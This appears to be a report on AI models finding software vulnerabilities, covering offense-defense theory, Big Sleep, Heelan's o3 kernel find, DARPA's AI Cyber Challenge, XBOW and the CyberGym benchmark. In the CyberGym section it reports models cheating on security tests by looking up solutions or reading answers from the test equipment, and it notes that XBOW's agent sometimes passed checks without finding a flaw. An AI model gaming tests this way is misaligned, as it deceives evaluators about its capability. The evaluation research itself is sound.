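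The two views conflict less when applied to different kinds of flaw. With cross-site scripting, the input that proves the flaw exists is often most of the attack, because getting the site to run a harmless script in a visitor's browser differs little from getting it to run a harmful one. Most of the work is finding the right page and field, and a description of the flaw reveals much of that. With a memory error in a modern browser, finding an input that crashes the program is only the first step. The April experiment used mainly web flaws, so it was likely to make discovery look harder than exploitation. A test on browsers would probably have made exploitation look harder.

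Whether finding flaws or exploiting them is harder also affects who benefits as models improve. A maintainer can fix a flaw without building an exploit, while an attacker has to find the flaw and exploit it. If models find many flaws but can exploit few of them, this should therefore favour defenders, provided that they act on the findings. Skilled human attackers could still write the exploits themselves, but at three weeks per exploit they could not use many flaws at once. On this view, the margin that mattered for well-defended software was the models' weakness at exploitation, and defenders could welcome progress in discovery as long as that weakness lasted.

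### When both sides find more flaws

Years before language models could find software flaws, theorists had asked how better discovery would affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled an attacker and a defender searching the same software in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the software contains N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender D, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N zero-days. The model assumes that the two searches are independent, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

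Suppose a program has ten flaws. If each side finds two, the defender has fixed a fifth of them, so the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. If better tools let each side find five, the attacker can expect 2.5. At eight each, the number falls back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. More discovery on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

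A head start changes the result much more. If only the attacker goes from two finds to five, it holds 4.0 zero-days, but if only the defender does, the attacker holds 1.0. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* forecast that AI would favour attackers only if it automated attacks but not the matching defences, or if attackers had access that some defenders lacked. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers gain even with identical tools, as long as both sides have found only a small part of the vulnerabilities.

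Before AI, defenders seem to have found only a small share of the bugs in software. In Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris puts the overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders find at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. If both sides search at random, the share of attackers' bugs that defenders have also found equals the share of all bugs that defenders have found. That would mean defenders had found less than a tenth of the bugs even in young software. This estimate is rough at best, because the overlap figures come from a model and depend on how one defines overlap.

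Automated searches may overlap much more than human ones, which would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do. In the example with five finds each, chance alone would give an overlap of 2.5 flaws, but if the overlap rose to four, the attacker would hold only one zero-day. Figures from Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeated searches imply that a second run of the same model found roughly 53% to 90% of the flaws the first had found. An attacker using another model or other instructions would share fewer finds with the defender, but probably more than the few per cent in Moussouris's figures.

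The argument so far assumes that the stock of flaws is finite and small enough to exhaust, but Lohn and Jackson were less sure. They modelled the rate of discovery as c × t^(−α), where t is the time spent, c sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly the rate falls. They used an α of 3 for basic fuzzing and about 0.4 for many people working separately and pooling their results.

Total finds level off if α is above 1 and keep growing if it is 1 or below. With an α of 3, counting from t = 1, a tool makes 99% of its finds by t = 10. A company that runs such a tool faster can find nearly everything it will ever find, perhaps before releasing the program. With an α of 0.4, total finds grow roughly as t^0.6, so doubling the time spent always yields about 50% more. Lohn and Jackson therefore favoured tools that find flaws faster, and warned that more creative tools, which can keep finding flaws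 long after release, could do more harm than good.

A language model that reads code and reasons about it seems closer to the human searchers than to a fuzzer, which by this argument is bad news for defenders. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* instead predicts that AI will eventually make the search dense enough to favour defence, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 while patches roll out slowly. The disagreement is about whether defenders have the resources to exhaust the supply of flaws that matter. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* still lists how plentiful vulnerabilities are and how easy they are to find among the unknowns.

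*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push it towards defence in either case. Faster patching is an obvious way to do that, and it exposes a gap in the simple model, which treats a flaw as gone once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that the maintainer publishes a patch for every flaw the defender finds, that half of all machines have installed each patch, and that attackers can work out every flaw from its patch. With ten flaws, the numbers become:

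| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds | Patched flaws still open on an average machine | Total the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the last row there are no zero-days, but the average machine is open to almost twice as many usable flaws as in the first row. That total is for a single moment and falls as people install the patches. Still, defenders could find flaws before attackers do and be worse off for a while, especially if models also write exploits quickly.

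Lohn and Jackson's estimates point to the same bottleneck. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25%, while writing patches instantly would cut it by only about 13%. But faster discovery can also lengthen the writing stage by giving maintainers more reports than they can handle. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that, as of an update of 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and several had asked the company to slow down.

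## Late 2024 and 2025: the first unknown flaws found with language models

The fourth of the five claims behind the discovery margin was the easiest to refute. It was that language models only recombine what people have published and so can't find a new flaw, which a single new flaw found by a model would disprove. Google announced one in the autumn of 2024, and others followed in 2025. But people shaped every search, and fuzzers, debuggers or other ordinary tools helped in most of them, so it is often hard to say how much the model contributed.

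### Google's Naptime and Big Sleep

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for zero-days in widely used software. Starting in mid-2023, some of its members built Naptime, a harness that gave a language model a human researcher's tools, including a source-code browser and a debugger. A sanitizer and an automatic check confirmed each crash.

In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand (2024) reported testing Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small generated programs with planted flaws. Models had done badly in Meta's own tests, which required them to answer with only the input that triggers the flaw and left no room to reason or experiment. Under those conditions OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tasks. With Naptime it scored 0.71 on single attempts and 1.00 when it had ten. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gain, since 20 attempts under Meta's conditions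 reached only 0.20.

The improvement was smaller on a harder set of memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but many of the programs could be crashed in an easy way that their designers hadn't intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score was 0.55, compared with 0.32 for 20 attempts with a sanitizer but without Naptime's other tools.

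These results support the suspicion that poor harnesses had made models look weaker than they were. They provide less evidence about discovery, because every test program was short and contained a flaw. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that "a large part of security research is finding the right places to look".

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Its first extensive test on real software was a search of the database program SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) describes how the staff gathered recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a change and its description, and asked it to look for related problems the change had not fixed. Security researchers call this variant analysis. The team thought it suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search because it gave them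 a starting point.

The agent found a flaw that made SQLite write to memory just before the start of a buffer. Its first hypothesis was vague, and its first test failed because the program lacked a component the test needed. It wrote a different test, which triggered a slightly different bug from the one it was targeting. It explained the cause accurately only after the crash. The code change it had started from was only loosely related to the flaw, so the staff had not directed it there. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw had appeared in an official release.

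Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw, partly because OSS-Fuzz tested SQLite without the affected feature. Project Zero then fuzzed a suitable version for 150 CPU-hours and didn't find it, but the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The team did not report the cost, how many changes the agent had examined or how many false alarms it had raised, so nobody outside Google can calculate the agent's success rate.

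Google called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The claim is narrow, since other AI tools had already found other kinds of flaws, as ITPro notes. DARPA (2024) reported that a competitor in a US government contest had found a bug in SQLite in August 2024, and Google decided to search there because of that discovery. The bug was a null-pointer error, which usually only crashes the program.

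In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers were preparing to use. Google's analysts had seen traces of the preparations but couldn't tell which vulnerability was involved. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that they passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. According to Google Cloud, only the attackers knew of the flaw, so it was a zero-day in the strict sense. But the people directing the search already knew there was something to find, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than the 2024 flaw. How much weaker depends on the clues, and Google refused to give details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

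A month later Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced 20 more flaws, mostly in the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick, Dataconomy (2025) reported. In a statement reprinted by Slashdot, Google said a human expert had checked the reports before they went out, but the agent had found and reproduced each flaw itself. The count doesn't show how much the flaws matter. It's FOSS described one FFmpeg flaw that Big Sleep found in the code for a video format used by a 1995 game, which led to a dispute between Google and FFmpeg's maintainers.

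### Heelan's hundred runs on kernel code

In May 2025 a security researcher used OpenAI's model o3, without an agent, to find a new flaw in the Linux kernel. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he had already found another flaw while reading the code of the kernel's file-sharing server. It was a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released, and he wanted to see whether o3 could find it too.

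He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, following the chain of function calls just far enough to include everything needed to understand the flaw. He also described the server, told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Then he ran the same request 100 times.

o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false positives, which brings the total to 102, so either one figure is slightly off or the groups overlap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Sonnet 3.7 on this test. That may be right, but if the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five.

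Heelan next gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering all the server's commands, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But in the output of the other runs, he found a report of a second use-after-free, which he hadn't known about and which has since been fixed. He doesn't say how many runs reported it. He puts the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50.

Heelan himself narrowed the search considerably by choosing the server, the files and the kind of flaw. The new flaw also involved the same piece of data as the one he already knew. A reader of his post said this made the find less surprising.

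On the other hand, o3 found the flaw from the text of the code alone, without a fuzzer or debugger. The flaw appears only when two connections share a session and one of them releases memory that the other is still using, so finding it takes more than matching a familiar pattern on one line. Several of o3's reports on the first flaw also improved on Heelan's proposed fix, which had overlooked this timing problem, though others made the same mistake.

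Since o3 could not run the code and produce a crash, an expert had to judge its reports by reading them. At the 1% hit rate of the longer test, that could mean going through hundreds of runs to find one flaw. Heelan doesn't give the cost of running the model, which took in about ten million tokens (word fragments) over the 100 longer runs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to develop systems that could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, whose results came out in August 2025. According to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, and the rules prohibited human interaction throughout. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

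The organisers set 63 flaws in real open-source programs, planting most of them by hand and modelling them on old published flaws. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it, so early accounts put the share found at 77%.

Language models were not responsible for all 54 flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs and triggered 34 of the 63 flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that these fuzzers had missed, and together they found 22 such flaws. Fuzzing alone could therefore have found about 32 of the 54. The organisers had deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find so they could test patching.

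Of the 22 flaws that the fuzzers did not find, 15 came from challenges in which the system received a recent code change and looked for flaws in it. The changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. The other seven flaws could have been anywhere in a whole program, so the systems were much better at checking a specified piece of code than at searching without a hint.

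Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain over fuzzing to the models, because three teams had added little else to basic fuzzing and all three found several flaws that it missed. The models helped when the input that triggered a flaw had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form inside it, or pass a condition that random bytes almost never satisfy. The researchers did not test the systems without the models, so their attribution is an inference.

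The final's best evidence of discovery comes from flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, one of which the maintainers had found and fixed in parallel. Zhang and colleagues, working from the full competition records, count 25 in ten projects, with every team finding at least one. Their fuzzing comparison covered only the 63 planted flaws, so it is unclear how many of the 25 needed a language model. The systems also received ready-made test programs that fed input into particular parts of the software, so people had already chosen which parts to test, though nobody told the systems what flaws were there.

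The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA's much-quoted $152 is the cost per successful task, which could be a patch or a verdict on somebody else's bug report. Dividing the total by the 79 distinct flaws, both planted and real, gives about $4,500 each. This figure is rough, because teams often paid to find the same flaw and the total also covers patches. It excludes two years of engineering.

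False alarms were fairly rare, since a system had to submit an input that made the program fail. At least 90% of these submissions were valid for five of the seven teams, compared with 62% for Theori, which placed third. Crashes in the teams' own systems affected the result more than false alarms did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably to the end. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team used models best. It nearly matches the order of the teams' spending on models, but that may partly reflect crashes, since a system stops spending when it crashes.

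DARPA then paid the finalists to search more real software, and by March 2026 they had found another 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### XBOW on HackerOne

The company XBOW tested its agent on HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. The companies judge the reports and pay for good ones. In mid-2025 the agent reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Axios called it the global leaderboard, but XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* claims only the US one.

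The agent attacked live websites without access to their source code. XBOW's staff limited the search to certain kinds of flaw, built software to score possible targets, and worked through some of the programmes' rules by hand. One programme expelled XBOW because the rules didn't allow automatic scanners. XBOW describes the findings as fully automated, but its security team reviewed each one before submitting it, as HackerOne's policy requires.

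XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and its breakdown covers 1,044 of them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted, not yet fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| "Informative" | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Programme owners had accepted 433 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 49%. Duplicates usually describe real flaws that the owner already knew about, and counting them raises the share to 72%. "Informative" reports aren't all mistakes either, since some programmes exclude whole classes of flaw. Still, these figures don't fit the company's statement elsewhere in the same account that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

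A place on the leaderboard also depends on volume, and XBOW's system can scan thousands of sites at once, which most human competitors can't do. The company doesn't say what the search cost. A flaw in one company's website also doesn't have the reach of a flaw in software that millions of people install. XBOW's most notable exception was a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access product from Palo Alto Networks. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

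XBOW's agent chose and adapted its attacks, but separate programs called validators decided whether they had worked. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025), who works at XBOW, explains why the company doesn't leave that decision to the model. Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of the positive results are right. Vulnerabilities are rare too, so a model that is usually right about a piece of code will still produce mostly false alarms. XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence that ordinary code can check. The agent still sometimes passed a check without having found a flaw, and the researchers had to tighten the check.

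XBOW also searched open-source web applications, where its agents had access to the code. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and had a backlog of about 650 more. Almost half of the 174 were cases of one common type of cross-site scripting. Dolan-Gavitt found that the hardest part to automate was tracking down the maintainers and sending them the reports.

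### How much the systems did alone

The table ranks the cases by how little people did during the search.

| Case, most autonomous first | What people did | What other software did | Unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Chose the programs and entry points beforehand | Large-scale fuzzing | 25 |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Chose kinds of flaw, reviewed reports | Scored targets, validated findings | Up to 433 |
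| Big Sleep, August 2025 | Reviewed reports; choice of targets undisclosed | Undisclosed | 20 |
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2024 | Chose the program and filtered the code changes | Debugger and built-in checks | 1 |
| Big Sleep, SQLite, 2025 | Knew of an attack in preparation and supplied clues | Undisclosed | 1, known to attackers |
| Heelan with o3 | Chose the code and kind of flaw, read every report | None | 1 |

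The middle of the ranking is debatable because Google disclosed so little about its 2025 finds. The two ends are clearer, but they would swap places if the cases were ranked by how much of the work the model did. The systems in DARPA's final ran without human intervention, but more than three-quarters of their budget went on ordinary computing, including the fuzzers. Heelan steered o3 closely, but o3 did all the reasoning that led to the new flaw. In none of the cases did a model work with both little human direction and little help from other tools.

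The claim that models can't find new flaws was wrong by the end of 2024. Big Sleep started from an existing code change and o3 from a known kind of flaw, but human researchers also get credit for finding variants of known flaws.

The claim that discovery is scarce held up better. Apart from XBOW's web flaws, the cases add up to fewer than 50 unknown vulnerabilities, while OSS-Fuzz had found more than 13,000 in under a decade. Agents taking the CyberGym benchmark in 2025 also came across only a handful of unknown flaws. Google and XBOW published their successes but not the number of failed searches, so readers can't tell whether the agents found a flaw in one program out of two or one out of a thousand.

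The targets were also narrow. Most of the finds were memory errors, common web flaws or bugs in programs already set up for fuzzing. Heelan's results suggest why nobody gave a model a whole operating system to search. When he gave o3 between three and four times as much code, about 12,000 lines and still a tiny part of the Linux kernel, its hit rate on the known flaw fell from 8% to 1%.

Expert time was also still a limit, but more of it now went into checking reports. Google and XBOW had specialists to do this. Small projects often didn't, and the maintainers of the download tool curl spent much of 2025 complaining about AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Heelan thought o3 was already worth using for an expert willing to sort through its output, even if only one in 50 of its reports was true, and he expected the ratio to improve.

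## CyberGym: how it tests models and what its scores mean

A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so anyone can count the failures as well as the successes. Readers could not do this with the announcements from Google and XBOW. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, over seven times as many as any earlier cybersecurity benchmark. The best score in their first paper was 11.9%, and by August 2026 the top system on the leaderboard had scored 97%.

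The CyberGym scores that companies publish measure how well a model reproduces known flaws from a description, so they don't show that the defenders' discovery margin has ended. CyberGym can also test agents without the description, and the paper reports using the same set-up to search current software for zero-days. Those results are better evidence about discovery, though far fewer people quote them.

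### Tasks from a fuzzer's catalogue

Each task began as a crash found by Google's OSS-Fuzz, which keeps the input that crashed a program and tries it on each day's new version until the crash goes away. The patch must then be among the last day's changes, so Wang and colleagues looked for the first change after which the program no longer crashed on the input. That gave them the versions of the program just before and just after the patch, and an input that triggers the flaw.

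The vulnerabilities still needed descriptions, so GPT-4.1 rewrote the short notes that programmers attach to each change, describing the flaw but leaving out how to repair it. It also rejected notes that covered several fixes or were too vague, such as one that read only "Fix illegal memory access". The researchers then re-ran the triggering inputs and removed near-duplicates.

The remaining 1,507 flaws come from 188 projects and became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Of these, 1,368 were already in ARVO, an older collection of OSS-Fuzz flaws, and the researchers added 139 newer ones. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code. The median description has 24 words, and the median patch changes seven lines.

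Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's filtering by hand on 300 flaws, half of them kept and half rejected. Six of the 150 kept flaws (4%) had descriptions with too little information to locate the flaw. That share hardly mattered when the best models failed four tasks out of five, but it is important for interpreting a claimed score of 97%.

The set is large but covers a narrow range of flaws. Nearly all are memory errors in C or C++ programs, of the kind that sanitizers detect. In most cases, the program reads memory it shouldn't. Only about one in seven crash reports describes a write to the wrong place, as in the photo viewer, and such writes are usually more useful to an attacker. Fuzzers were able to find every flaw in the set, though not necessarily quickly. The researchers cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects.

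### A crash before the patch and none after it

An agent succeeds if its input makes the sanitizer stop the unpatched program but not the patched one. Suppose the task is the caption flaw in the photo viewer. A photo with an overlong caption crashes only the unpatched version. An agent that has misunderstood the flaw will probably produce a photo that crashes neither version. If it triggers a different flaw, say in the code for colours, its photo will crash both, because the patch didn't change that code. Nobody has to judge the agent's explanation to score the result.

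The test can still fail a correct answer if the patch was incomplete, because the right input then crashes both versions. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects while examining the agents' crashes, and they replaced the patched programs with later versions that fixed the flaws properly. The test can also pass a wrong answer. A patch may reject a malformed file before it reaches a different flaw, so an agent that triggered that flaw would get credit for the listed one. This should be uncommon because the patches are so small.

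The agent can try its inputs on the unpatched program as often as its budget allows, but in the standard test it doesn't get the patched version. It can therefore tell when an input causes a crash, but not whether the crash comes from the bug that the patch fixes.

### Four amounts of help

CyberGym has four numbered levels, and each higher level gives the model more information. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on all four with OpenHands, a general-purpose harness for programming agents.

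| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a crash trace, which lists the functions and lines running at the time of the crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | 17.1% |

The headline score is for Level 1. Wang and colleagues explained in their first paper that discovery is much harder to measure fairly, because an open-ended search depends so much on chance. Research on fuzzing recommends 30 runs of 24 hours each per program. For 1,507 tasks, that would take about 124 years of running time for each model.

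One published run shows how much a Level 1 description can reveal. For a flaw in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, the description identified the faulty function and its failure to check that one part of an image file was long enough. The agent, using GPT-4.1, searched for the function's name and read the surrounding code. It found a sample file of the right type among the project's tests, installed a tool to inspect it, and wrote a small file in which the relevant part was too short. The first version had no effect, but after a slight change the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer.

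This is real work, and the agents typically tried only about ten inputs per task, far fewer than a fuzzer would. But someone else had already noticed that the check was missing.

The Level 3 result is the most surprising of the four. GPT-4.1 was given the patch, which shows the faulty lines and how the programmers fixed them, and it still failed on 83% of the tasks. Its main difficulty was therefore constructing a file that would pass all the program's earlier checks and reach the faulty line in the right state, rather than finding the flaw. A later model could raise its Level 1 score a great deal by getting better at constructing inputs, without getting better at noticing flaws.

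Level 0 comes closest to testing discovery, but it is an odd test. An agent scores nothing for finding a flaw other than the listed one, even a more serious one. In the first paper, agents at Level 0 triggered slightly more crashes from unlisted flaws than agents given a description did. On the other hand, every program is certain to contain a flaw, as in other tests on known flaws.

The description multiplied GPT-4.1's success rate by 2.7, compared with 13 for GPT-4 in the April 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the CyberGym agents could read the source code and only had to cause a crash, whereas GPT-4 had to carry out an attack. Still, the figures are consistent with the suspicion that the early experiment exaggerated how much discovery in particular was holding models back.

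The gap is even smaller for flaws disclosed after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Wang and colleagues counted 142 of these, and the model reproduced eight with the description and five without. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable ratio, but the five rediscoveries are hard to explain as memory, and they led the researchers to search for real zero-days.

### The first scores

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models at Level 1 in OpenHands, allowing each up to 100 steps per task. A full run cost about $3,000, or $2 per task. To save money, they mostly switched off "thinking", the long reasoning some models produce before they act. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks, 17.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 11.9% and GPT-4.1 with 9.4%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 3.6%. Three models that other groups had trained specifically to fix software bugs solved 2.0%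 or less.

GPT-5's 22.0%, often quoted as the best early score, comes from a separate test on a random subset of 300 tasks, with reasoning set to high. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the same subset. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking solved 19.3%, eight tasks fewer than GPT-5's best result, which is too small a difference to show which model was better. The 22.0% also isn't comparable with Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9%, which comes from the full set.

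All the models did much better on flaws that a very short input could trigger. The table groups the tasks by the length of the input that OSS-Fuzz used to trigger each flaw.

| Length of OSS-Fuzz's input | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 bytes | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 bytes | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 bytes | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bytes | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 bytes | 6.2% | 11.9% |
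| 100,000 bytes or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

About two-thirds of the tasks have inputs longer than 100 bytes. Wang and colleagues treat length as a rough sign of how complex the program's input format is, and conclude that agents struggle with complex formats. But most of the drop in success rates comes before 100 bytes. Claude Sonnet 4 did no worse on the longest inputs than on those a tenth or a hundredth as long, so length alone can't explain the difficulty. An 800-byte file usually has a structure that an agent can get wrong, which an eight-byte file has little room for.

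Some failures had little to do with understanding code, and changing how the model approaches the task could fix them. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 ended about 30% of its Level 1 runs too early, either giving up or wrongly reporting success. In 19%, it wrote out long inputs character by character instead of writing a short program to generate them, which often broke the harness.

Different set-ups also solved different tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the model, four harnesses each scored between 7.2% and 9.4%, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks. All eleven models together solved 27.2%, compared with 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. A company could therefore raise its score a lot without a better model by combining several agents, as long as it could tell which agent had triggered the right flaw.

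### Whether the models remembered the flaws

To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

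None of the four differences is statistically significant, and three are in the opposite direction from what memory would produce. But the test is not very sensitive. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by two-fifths on the newer flaws, and because there were only 142 of them, that could still be chance. The results rule out memory accounting for most of the scores in 2025, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

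Comparing scores on flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff can't rule out contamination in 2026 models trained on data from after April 2025, because CyberGym contains no flaws newer than that month. The benchmark itself has also been online since June 2025, so later training data may have included it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview describes efforts to limit such contamination across its benchmarks.

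An agent with web access might also look up the answer during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a different set of security tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes when the instructions didn't forbid it. Some models searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing equipment. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't end it. The figure doesn't carry over to CyberGym, which requires a working input instead of a secret phrase. But the agent in the GraphicsMagick run downloaded a missing tool, so it had at least some network access. Developers reporting a score should say how much access their agent had and whether anyone read the logs.

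### A search of 431 projects

The CyberGym study's most direct evidence about discovery comes from an experiment separate from its 1,507 tasks. Wang and colleagues gave agents only the code for the latest versions of 431 projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, as at Level 0, and let them look for any flaw. The projects came with 1,748 test programs, each feeding input into one part of the software.

GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the researchers identified seven zero-days. GPT-5, with reasoning set to high, caused 56 crashes and found 22 zero-days. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the total was 25. The researchers checked that nobody had disclosed these flaws before, so as far as anyone could establish, they were zero-days in the strict sense.

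The researchers reported how much they had searched, so their finds also give a success rate. GPT-5 found one zero-day for about every 79 test programs and GPT-4.1 one for every 250. Even these low rates were hard to achieve, because OSS-Fuzz had been running on these projects around the clock, in many cases for years. The researchers also had far fewer reports to sort for each flaw than Heelan did, because a sanitizer had already discarded everything that didn't crash. About two in five of GPT-5's crashes led to a separate new flaw, while Heelan estimated that one in 50 of o3's reports was true.

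The overlap bears on whether attackers and defenders will find the same flaws. GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws GPT-4.1 found, or 57%, far more than the few per cent that Moussouris gave for human searchers. If the two searches had been independent, that overlap would imply a pool of only about 39 flaws within the models' reach (7 × 22 ÷ 4). They weren't independent, since both models will have found the easiest flaws first, so the real pool is probably larger. A stronger model would also have more flaws within its reach.

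Nine more zero-days turned up by accident during the benchmarking. The agents had produced 759 inputs that crashed patched programs, and 35 of these still crashed the latest versions. After the researchers removed duplicates and flaws already reported, nine remained, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. Together with the 25, they bring the study's total to 34. By the time of publication, maintainers had patched ten of the 34, and four had CVE numbers.

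Published counts differ. The same paper's introduction gives ten accidental finds instead of nine, which would make the total 35. The CyberGym website also gives 35, but lists 17 incomplete patches instead of 18. One flaw has probably moved between the two lists. One of the incomplete patches left its flaw open in the latest version of the program, so that flaw could reasonably be counted in either. The first version of the study, from June 2025, reported 15 zero-days because it came out before the search with GPT-5.

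### From 18% to 97%

Developers soon began to publish CyberGym scores for their own models, including the open-weight models Kimi and GLM. Anthropic reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66.6%, and in April Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 84.5%. The last two scores are practically equal, since they differ by about 21 of 1,507 tasks and another run could easily reverse their order.

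The higher figures belong to larger systems, which may combine several models or agents and add their own tools for analysing code.

| Entry | Level 1 score | What took the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | One model, full set |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | One model, 300 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 51% | One model, full set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6%, later 74% | One model, full set |
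| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | One model, full set |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | One model |
| Microsoft's MDASH | 88.45% | Larger system |
| Sangfor AI | 93.2% | Larger system |
| TrendAI's AESIR | 97.0% | Larger system |

The MDASH score comes from *CyberGym Benchmark*, an unsigned wiki page that attributes it to Microsoft. The two highest scores come from the August 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced by TrendAI when it announced its own first place. All three are good evidence of what a company can get out of current models with enough engineering, but they shouldn't be used to extend a trend line that starts with the scores of single models.

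Even the single-model scores reflect progress in both models and harnesses, because every model needs a harness. Sonnet 4.5 scored 28%, and Anthropic attributed part of the gain over the original results to "more effective scaffolding", according to depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*. Depthfirst, a security company, built a system that scored roughly 53%, about 90% higher than Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74% instead of 66.6%, following a later correction by Anthropic, although the model hadn't changed. That cuts Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16.5 points to nine, unless the same correction would have raised Mythos Preview's score too.

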